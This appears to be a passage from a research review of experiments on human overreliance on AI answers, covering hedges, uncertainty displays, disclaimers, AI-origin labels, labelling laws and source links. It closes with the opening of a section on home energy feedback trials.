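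First-person hedges may also have worked partly as a general warning, making people wary of the whole system. People who saw them accepted 48% of wrong answers that carried a hedge and 56% of those that didn't, while people who never saw hedges accepted 67%. In the group that saw hedges, a hedge also lowered acceptance of right answers, from 93% to 89%. This wording was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but people who saw it were also less inclined to use the system in future, rating this 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no hedges.

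Impersonal hedges seem to have reduced acceptance only of the answers that carried them, and by similar amounts whether the AI was right or wrong. Acceptance fell from 67% to 52% when the AI was wrong and from 95% to 83% when it was right. With about 90 people in each group and four questions of each kind, these comparisons are better treated as leads for further research than as established effects.

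### Less reliance whatever the answer

Other signals make people rely less on AI without clearly helping them decide when to rely on it. When Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words in an AI's answers, people accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, measured a general fall in reliance among 240 people who predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. The AI's uncertainty came either from randomness in the data, since people with the same recorded characteristics can have very different costs, or from limited knowledge, for example because its training data included few similar people. Both kinds made people rely less on the predictions than when the AI showed no uncertainty, and randomness had the stronger effect. People also found the system slightly more satisfying and useful when it showed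 uncertainty.

An average fall in reliance does not show whether reliance fell more for the worse predictions than for the better ones, and it can hide opposite responses. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), by the same researchers, reports that high uncertainty lowered trust, while low uncertainty raised it above its level when people saw only a prediction. That experiment also had 240 participants and used the same task.

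Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, studied the same two kinds of uncertainty in house prices. In each of two experiments, 80 people estimated prices, saw a range from an AI and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured behaviour by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves toward the AI's estimate, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). Someone who first says $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and settles on $350,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Here, the AI's estimate is the middle of its range.

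People relied less on the AI as its uncertainty grew. In the second experiment, some participants saw a separate rating for each kind of uncertainty. Their average weight of advice was 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high, and at least half of the responses in the very high case ignored the advice completely. Unlike Asrzad and colleagues, Holstein and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain this, because they excluded anyone who failed a test on the concepts. It is still unsettled whether people care about the source of uncertainty as well as the amount.

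People may well be right to give less weight to wide ranges, because in the first house-price experiment wider ranges came with worse estimates. The middle of the AI's range was off by three quarters of the stated uncertainty, so an estimate with 40% uncertainty missed the true price by 30%. But the weight of advice measures only how far people move toward the advice, and someone who rejects a poor estimate may return to an even worse one of their own.

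### No improvement in decisions

That problem appeared in the multiple-choice part of the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where people chose an answer as well as estimating the AI's chance of being right. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates improved but their choices were no more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, which ranged up to professional level. Participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

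Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail would help. Their experiment closely followed the one by Kim and colleagues, with eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and an AI that was right on four. The 192 participants, nearly all of them graduates, could open the AI's links or use a Google search panel on the same screen. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning with a score for each step. A fourth saw words shaded red according to how improbable the model had found them. The researchers recorded people's answers, clicks and searches:

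| Uncertainty display | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays reduced overreliance, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. The score for the whole answer made people slightly less confident in their own final answers, but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI or checked it.

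Shading individual words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the detail reassured people. The effect was only modestly significant in an experiment with many outcomes, so it needs repeating. Some participants found that the shading drew their attention to what they should check, while others called it "visual noise". The shading shares a weakness with the highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested, because a word can be improbable even when the fact it states is not in doubt. Holstein and colleagues cite a related finding that programmers became more efficient when a tool highlighted code that was likely to be wrong, but not when it highlighted code to which the model had given a low probability.

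The reasoning diagram instead discouraged people from checking. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant saw no need to check because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". The diagram made people less confident in their own answers, but they appear to have treated studying it as a form of checking, much like the interviewee who took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer.

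Less checking did not noticeably harm accuracy, perhaps because checking such difficult questions was not very effective. One participant reported checking the information carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the three displays used different graphics and the word shading used a different method of calculating uncertainty.

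Earlier studies that showed people an AI's uncertainty also had mixed results. Holstein and colleagues cite one experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but did not significantly improve their performance, and a set of three experiments in which information about uncertainty did improve performance.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because participants could act on their doubts in different ways. Kim and colleagues let participants search for a better answer, and those without AI got 74% of the questions right. Steyvers and colleagues told participants to use their own knowledge and the AI's reply. Because the participants' knowledge was weaker than the AI's, doubt alone could not have raised their accuracy much.

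How much people overrely on AI without a signal matters too. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges reduced the acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52%. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people accepted 52% of wrong answers with no signal. Many of them said they already knew that chatbots make things up, and the search panel in front of them encouraged checking. A hedge cannot add much caution when people are already cautious. The two experiments used different AI answers, so the matching figures may be a coincidence, but they are a reason not to assume that hedges would have as large an effect today as in 2023, when Kim and colleagues collected their data.

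The form of the indicator probably matters too. "I'm not sure, but..." uses ordinary language and appears where the reader expects the answer. A percentage or diagram takes more interpretation, and some people read it as evidence that the AI has been careful. But form cannot fully explain the difference, because the impersonal hedges were equally plain and had weaker effects.

Finally, few of these signals accurately indicated which answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, and Warren and colleagues showed high and low confidence regardless of correctness. Villavicencio and colleagues used a model's own uncertainty scores without correcting them, and participants noticed that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers. These designs can show how people respond to a signal, but they limit how much the signal can help. The large gains in Li and Steyvers's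 experiment with coloured dots came from much more informative confidence scores.

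## General warnings that the AI can be wrong

ChatGPT displays the same notice whatever the user asks: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A fixed warning like this can prompt users to check answers but, unlike a confidence signal, can't show them which ones to doubt.

A general warning can also improve decisions by correcting a user's estimate of the AI's overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on every topic, but a user thinks it is right 98% of the time. On topics she knows well, she is right 90% of the time and should keep her own answers, but she defers to the AI because she overrates it. A warning that lowered her estimate to 85% would lead her to keep her own answers there. If it lowered her estimate to 50%, however, she would also reject the AI's answers on topics where she is right only 60% of the time, and would get fewer of those questions right.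 The usual warnings give no figure, so users have to guess how far to lower their estimate.

### A disclaimer and two alternatives

Bo and colleagues compared a fixed disclaimer with two other interventions, using the logic questions and jars of beans described earlier. They randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 100. The control group saw GPT-4o's recommended answer with a short explanation. A second group saw the same advice followed by a request to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. The fourth saw an explanation that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves. On the bean questions, this meant doing the last step of the calculation.

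The table shows useful reliance, overreliance and the ratio between them. For the bean estimates, people count as relying on the advice if they moved their estimate more than halfway towards it.

| Task | What people saw | Useful reliance | Overreliance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Advice only | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Logic | Advice with disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Logic | Advice with highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
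| Logic | Advice with answer unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |
| Estimates | Advice only | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Estimates | Advice with disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
| Estimates | Advice with highlighting | 80% | 58% | 1.37 |
| Estimates | Advice with answer unstated | 45% | 45% | 1.01 |

Overreliance on the logic questions was lower with all three interventions. Useful reliance was also lower with highlighting and unstated answers, though not significantly. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt the habit of accepting advice without making the advice harder to use. People with the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the control group, while people with the other two interventions spent longer. Highlighting also required people to interpret the colours and may have confused them.

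None of the interventions significantly improved the ratio on the bean estimates. One likely reason is that people had less to check. They could reread a logic question and compare it with the AI's argument, but many of the beans were out of sight and the researchers had asked participants not to use outside help. With the disclaimer, people became somewhat less willing to follow both good and bad advice. Leaving the answer unstated reduced useful reliance more, from 91% to 67% if any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, perhaps because some people didn't think the calculation was worth the effort.

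The evidence that the disclaimer improved the ratio on the logic questions is weaker than its p-value of 0.04 suggests. That value means that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the disclaimer did nothing. But the researchers tested the ratio 12 times, across three interventions, two tasks and several definitions of reliance, without correcting for the number of tests. They also compared each intervention only with the control group, and the ratios of 1.62 for the disclaimer and 1.54 for unstated answers are too close to show that the disclaimer worked better.

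No intervention significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers. Only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right, so many people who resisted bad advice kept a wrong answer of their own. The disclaimer did seem to leave some useful doubt. Among people who followed the AI on the logic questions, only the disclaimer group gained less confidence from bad advice than from good advice.

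### Where warnings helped

Some of the same researchers had already tested a disclaimer with students doing real coursework. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 199 computer science students in Canada used a GPT-4 tutor for a database assignment. The students answered the first question on their own, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. For about half of them, chosen at random, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them for accuracy.

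The question was hard and the tutor often explained it badly. On average, students' scores fell by 0.10 out of 1 after using it, while their confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw disclaimers and by 0.14 among those who didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw disclaimers also wrote longer messages to the tutor, perhaps because they explained the problem more carefully.

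The setting was more realistic than most, but we can't conclude from the result that students became better at recognising bad advice. The tutor was doing more harm than good on this question, so a disclaimer that made students ignore all its advice, good or bad, would also have protected their scores. With a better tutor, ignoring the advice might have lowered their scores.

Warnings have also worked where people could easily see the right answer for themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants in three experiments diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether images of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. A fictional AI advised them on 60 images and repeatedly made the same type of mistake. They then classified 25 more images without the AI, which showed whether they had picked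 up its bias.

In the first experiment, some people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. These statements are equivalent, but the one about errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions and from repeating the AI's mistakes later. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced how much of the AI's bias people picked up. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but people with AI advice still made more errors than a group without it.

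These experiments are the best evidence that a general warning can be enough to change behaviour. However, they used a simple visual task in which the AI's errors followed a pattern and participants could compare its answers with a picture on the screen. A chatbot user who asks about an unfamiliar drug has no such picture to check the answer against.

### Where warnings made little difference

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the wording that ChatGPT uses. The researchers gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw feedback labelled as ChatGPT's that argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time without one.

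These students were already reluctant to take the advice, which left little reliance for the warning to reduce. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice-taking. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The experiment did not measure overreliance, because the researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous and following ChatGPT was therefore not necessarily a mistake.

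In the first experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), 603 American adults read either an unrelated article or a clearly misleading one written by AI. The misleading article made a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Adding ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after it had no significant effect on people's trust in AI or on how much they agreed with the article's claims.

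Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI-generated text can be biased or false. They trusted AI less, but the article influenced them about as much as it did people who had read no warning. In a second experiment, with 620 people, a short note after the article said that fact-checkers had found it misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The note reduced the article's influence, and combining it with a longer warning left no detectable influence. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had read only the warning may not have known enough economics to find the flaws.

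### From doubt to a changed decision

People can become more doubtful and still believe a false claim. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people deal with false AI answers and distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to check it, finding the error, and changing a decision as a result. A user who checks may still miss the error, for example by consulting a page that contains the same mistake.

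Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review measured whether people relied on the AI's answers, but the review classes only two as examining whether people doubted those answers and six as examining whether they checked them. So when a warning doesn't change people's decisions, researchers often can't tell whether people overlooked the warning, doubted the answer but didn't check it, or checked it and missed the error.

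*Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025), a pilot study, found that making ChatGPT's disclaimer more visible led people to take longer over their responses and do more to monitor and adjust their own work. Both changes suggest greater care, but neither shows that people found more errors or accepted fewer wrong answers.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. This conclusion may be a little harsh because it relies heavily on the experiments by Kıyak and colleagues, whose participants took little advice to begin with, and by Spearing and colleagues, who tested a persuasive article instead of answers to users' questions. The review does not include the classroom and tissue-image experiments, which had more favourable results.

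It also identifies a more promising kind of warning, which describes where a particular AI tends to fail. In a 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three tasks. For example, if a notice said that an assistant often gets dates wrong, people would know to check the answers that contain dates. Unlike a fixed warning, this kind of notice can help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

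### Can disclaimers raise confidence?

Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that users can take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the AI more as a result. In the study, 52 people rated their trust in short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI systems. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. The average rating was 3.94 out of 5, and a few people commented that a disclaimer had increased their trust.

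The study's design is too weak to support the claim. The main evidence is those comments, which don't show that trust was higher with a disclaimer than without one. Participants made no decisions, so the study could not measure overreliance. The question about how much the disclaimer had influenced them also seems to have confused people, who gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer. The highest average, for bold disclaimers, was only 3.40, and the disclaimer's position had no significant effect.

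The idea itself remains plausible. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on how people judge AI-generated scientific texts. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference, but people rated texts as more credible when a disclaimer described either the AI's limitations or its strengths. They may have responded more to getting additional information than to what the information was. Across the three experiments, the type of disclaimer had little effect. These experiments also measured ratings rather than decisions.

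### The decline of medical disclaimers

Warnings within AI answers have become less common in at least one high-stakes field, medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to language models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted statements that the AI was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

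The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies changed from year to year. But the disclaimer rate also fell among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. In tests with medical images, models that made more accurate diagnoses tended to include fewer disclaimers.

Disclaimers were also less common where mistakes would be most dangerous. Across all the models, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions.

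More recent models vary widely in how often they include a disclaimer. For *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Of these answers, 11% included a disclaimer that the AI was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one models included one in less than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. The researchers found no clear trend from older to newer models.

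Advice to see a professional, which Sharma and colleagues did not count as a disclaimer, was far more common. It appeared in 85% of the answers that Flathers and colleagues collected, and in 95% when the question came from a patient or a relative. This advice at least gives people a specific way to check the answer, but when nearly every answer includes it, people can't use it to tell which problems most need a doctor.

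Neither study tested whether disclaimers affect what patients do, so the decline doesn't prove that people now accept more wrong medical answers. Both also used developer interfaces, and a company can show a fixed notice in its app even if the model never writes a disclaimer.

### The case for and against general warnings

A general warning is easy to add, takes little of the user's time, and is true of every current chatbot. It doesn't require an estimate of whether a particular answer is right. It may also help new users who assume that a computer doesn't make things up. Bo, Kumar and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce overreliance, but acknowledge that the effect may wear off. The favourable experiments suggest that warnings can reduce overreliance, especially when users know enough to act on their doubts.

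The main objection to general warnings is that they don't identify which answers are likely to be wrong, and this makes them less useful as AI improves. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a user who checks 100 answers at random will find about 5 errors. Few people will keep checking for so little reward, and those who come to distrust the AI in general lose much of its benefit.

Companies may also use warnings to shift responsibility to users. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case about misleading information from an airline's chatbot. The airline argued the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The case suggests companies can't rely on customers to check one part of a website against another, though it doesn't settle how much protection a prominent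 warning would give.

Courts have treated professionals differently. They have penalised lawyers for submitting invented citations, on the grounds that lawyers have a duty to verify what they file. Customers and students have less time and expertise for such checks, and some don't think they should have to do them. In the classroom experiment, one student wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would count against the tutor, not the student. Others asked for citations to the textbook or course material to make the tutor's answers easier to check.

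## Labels of AI origin and links to sources

A source link helps users check a particular answer, which a general warning does not. A provenance label shows only who or what made something, not whether it is accurate. For example, a genuine photograph of a flood can circulate captioned with the wrong place and year.

A label of AI origin on a chatbot's answers would be no more informative than a fixed disclaimer, because AI wrote all of them. Labels can be more informative on social media, where AI images appear among photographs. Several recent experiments have tested them there, mainly to find out whether they help people tell true posts from false ones or only make people doubt AI content in general.

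### How labels are made and lost

A platform can learn that an image is AI-made in three main ways. The person who posts it can say so. The tool that made it can attach metadata, information stored in the file alongside the image. For example, Content Credentials, which follow an industry standard called C2PA, record details such as the tool, the author and later edits, with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. The tool can also add an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which is a pattern in the image that detection software can recognise.

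Any of these can fail before a user sees a label. People may not disclose that they used AI. Taking a screenshot removes C2PA metadata, as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. A platform may not read the marks in a file, or may put the label in the post's description, which takes users a click or two to reach.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI-generated posts. In September 2026, they used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted them from empty accounts. Fifteen of the 17 files contained detectable marks of AI origin, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The rate ranged from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of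 the marks were missing, although Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect their own companies' marks. If someone reposted such a file on another platform, it could easily go unlabelled.

Three of the researchers also checked 500 public posts for deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made or manipulated scenes that viewers could take for real. Most of the posts came from searches on subjects such as war and floods. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers found in posts on such subjects, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The percentage is approximate because the sample was small and people can't always recognise AI images.

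### Belief in true and false posts

The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues is especially informative because it included both true and false claims, with both AI-made and human-made images. They showed 24 social media posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked whether they believed each claim. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third group saw labelling that was wrong for a third of the posts. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none:

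| Post | Effect of labels on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | Lower |
| True claim, AI-made image | Lower |
| False claim, human-made image | Higher |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

People seem to have treated a label as evidence that the claim was false and, to some extent, a missing label as evidence that it was true. They did so even when some labels were wrong. But the effects were small. People rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't.

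To find out whether labels made people better at separating true claims from false ones, the researchers calculated each participant's sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here, z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a sensitivity of 0. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no general tendency to believe or disbelieve claims, correct judgments would fall from about 59% to about 58%. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so labels may not have harmed people's judgment, but there is no sign that they improved it.

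Labels had little chance to help in this design because half of the AI images came with true claims, so knowing that an image was AI-made did not indicate whether the claim was true. If most AI images in a real feed accompanied false claims, people who distrusted labelled posts would usually be right. That distrust would become less useful as more publishers used AI images to illustrate accurate stories.

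Other experiments also found that labels can lower belief in accurate content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people in total evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but also reduced belief in the posts, even when the claims were true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on text with a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the usual online volunteers. People rated an article as less accurate when a label attributed it to AI, but the label had few wider effects.

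According to The Debrief, an experiment with more than 400 people, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, found that disclosing the use of AI made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible. This conflicts with the findings on images, where labels reduced belief in false claims, so researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone bases a label on its result.

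The wording of a label can also affect how people respond. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people reacted more favourably to AI-made news images when they read that the images protected someone's privacy than when they read that the images saved money. But even with an explanation, people trusted the organisation less when it used AI images than when it used photographs.

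### The implied truth effect

Labels can change how people see posts that don't have one. In an experiment reported in 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues attached fact-checking warnings to some false headlines. People became more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings, apparently because they assumed these had passed a check. The researchers called this the implied truth effect.

AI labels seem to have a similar effect. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found the same with Instagram-style posts in Germany. They estimated that the effect on unlabelled images was about a fifth as large as the direct effect of a label. This effect on unlabelled images may explain why people in the experiment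 by Höltervennhoff and colleagues were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images when they saw labels elsewhere.

A fifth is small for a single image, but it adds up when most AI images have no label. Suppose a platform labels 33 out of 100 deepfakes and each label lowers that image's perceived authenticity by 10 points. The labels remove 330 points in total. If each of the 67 unlabeled deepfakes gains 2 points, the total gain is 134 points, which offsets about 40% of the benefit. This calculation assumes that the effects are the same for every image and leaves out genuine photographs, which people would be right to see as more authentic.

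People also judge for themselves whether an image is AI-made. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some photographs carried a credit and some AI images carried a label. Many people believed that even the real photograph was AI-made, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. Demand for the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the image was AI-made, even when it was authentic.

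### Sharing and persuasion

Evidence on whether labels of AI origin reduce sharing is mixed. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels about how content was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. A label of AI origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts, while a warning about misleading content was better at discouraging sharing. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels of AI origin made people less willing to share political posts, including true ones.

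*See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 60 high school students in Henan, China. A simple AI label reduced students' trust in news posts with AI images and their willingness to share them. The same kind of label increased trust when it identified an account as an AI bot that replied to other users. These differences are tentative because each group had only about 20 students, but they suggest that a label's effect depends on what people expect from the content.

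Labeling an argument as AI-generated seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that most participants believed the labels, and that the messages still changed people's views by almost 10 points.

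The result is similar to Spearing and colleagues' finding about disclaimers. People who know that AI wrote an argument may still not know what is wrong with it. However, people persuaded by an AI-written argument are not necessarily overrelying on AI, since the argument may be sound.

### What labelling laws require

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, companies that provide AI systems must ensure that people know when they are interacting with one, and must add machine-readable marks to content that AI generates or alters. Those who use AI systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review or editorial control. As Rijsbosch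 and colleagues note, people who use AI in a purely personal capacity are exempt, which could cover many people who post deepfakes on social media.

The EU delayed only one part of these rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies four more months to add machine-readable marks if their systems were on the market before 2 August. That period ended on 2 December 2026, and companies that don't comply now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Companies can sign a voluntary code to help show that they comply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the code combines signed metadata with invisible watermarks, so one mark may survive if a file loses the other.

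Marking files alone won't ensure that users see a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test before the December deadline, but most of their files already contained marks, and some platforms failed to act on them. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent deepfake labels as one way the largest platforms can reduce risks, but does not directly require them.

China introduced its own labelling rules in March 2025, and they took effect that September, as Chen and colleagues note. The rules apply both to companies that provide AI and to platforms that share content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe them as part of a wider campaign against harmful online content, including misinformation.

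Both sets of rules regulate disclosure, even if they are meant to influence reliance. The European Commission expects its rules to help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". But Article 50 requires companies to disclose that AI is involved, not how likely an answer is to be right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine usually knows they are talking to an AI, and a reminder gives them no reason to doubt one answer more than another. A company could follow these rules completely without reducing overreliance on its chatbot.

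### Whether source links help

A source link lets users check an AI's answer against something outside the AI. But people who never open the link may take its presence as proof that the answer is correct.

Kim, who led the experiment on first-person hedges, later tested source links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three source links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

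| What came with Theta's answer | Gave Theta's answer when it was right | Gave Theta's answer when it was wrong | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 44% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 51% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what a reliability indicator should do. But when the sources came with an explanation, people accepted 77% of wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw the answer alone. Overreliance was high partly because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly without help.

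Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave people a clue that the answer was wrong. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so Brazil's share is only about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally on three questions, so some of the gap may come from differences between the questions.

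### How often people open the links

When Kim and colleagues provided links to sources, people opened at least one in only 26% of cases. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, the rate was 56% among people who saw no uncertainty display, perhaps because the participants were graduates answering medical questions and were more careful. Both experiments asked people to find the right answer, so these rates may not reflect everyday use.

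When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the answers right, compared with 24% for those who left the links closed and 20% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful, which could explain part of the difference. Even people who opened a link were usually wrong, although the sources were relevant and mostly accurate. To benefit, they also had to find the relevant passage and notice that it contradicted Theta.

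People who check linked sources can catch a convincing mistake. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely to answer questions. One participant asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until they found the error through the sources. Participants reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and in 7 of these they had checked sources.

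Links also made people more confident, whether or not Theta was right. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7 if Theta was right, and from 4.9 to 5.4 if it was wrong. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and one called missing links "a red flag".

This could be a problem in products whose links are less dependable than those in the experiment. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate sources and many statements that their sources did not support. Someone who doesn't open the links can't tell poorly supported answers from well-supported ones.

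## How much energy feedback saves, and what comparison with neighbours adds

Home energy reports cut household electricity use by 1% to 2% on average. Older and smaller studies of energy feedback found savings several times larger. The reasons for that gap matter here because most of the AI experiments described so far were also short, and many used volunteers.

### How the trials work

Some home energy reports contain more than the basic comparison and tips. Costa and Kahn (2010), in *Energy Conservation "Nudges" and Environmentalist Ideology*, studied one from California. Its front page compared the household with its neighbours in general and with the fifth of them that used the least energy. It also rated the household "great", "good" or "room for improvement". The back page showed a green star for every month in which the household had used less than in the same month a year earlier,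 and gave three tips with the estimated dollars each would save in a year.

The utility chooses recipients at random, so nobody signs up, and anyone who doesn't want the reports has to contact the utility to stop them. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2012) reports that about 0.6% of recipients in the average programme opted out this way in the first year. Most recipients don't know they are part of an experiment, so they aren't trying to please a researcher.

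Most trials randomise individual households. The Californian utility randomised clusters of neighbouring blocks, because the company that produced the reports expected neighbours to talk about them and therefore save more. But in a later survey, people who got reports were less likely than the control group to say they discussed their electricity bills with friends and neighbours.

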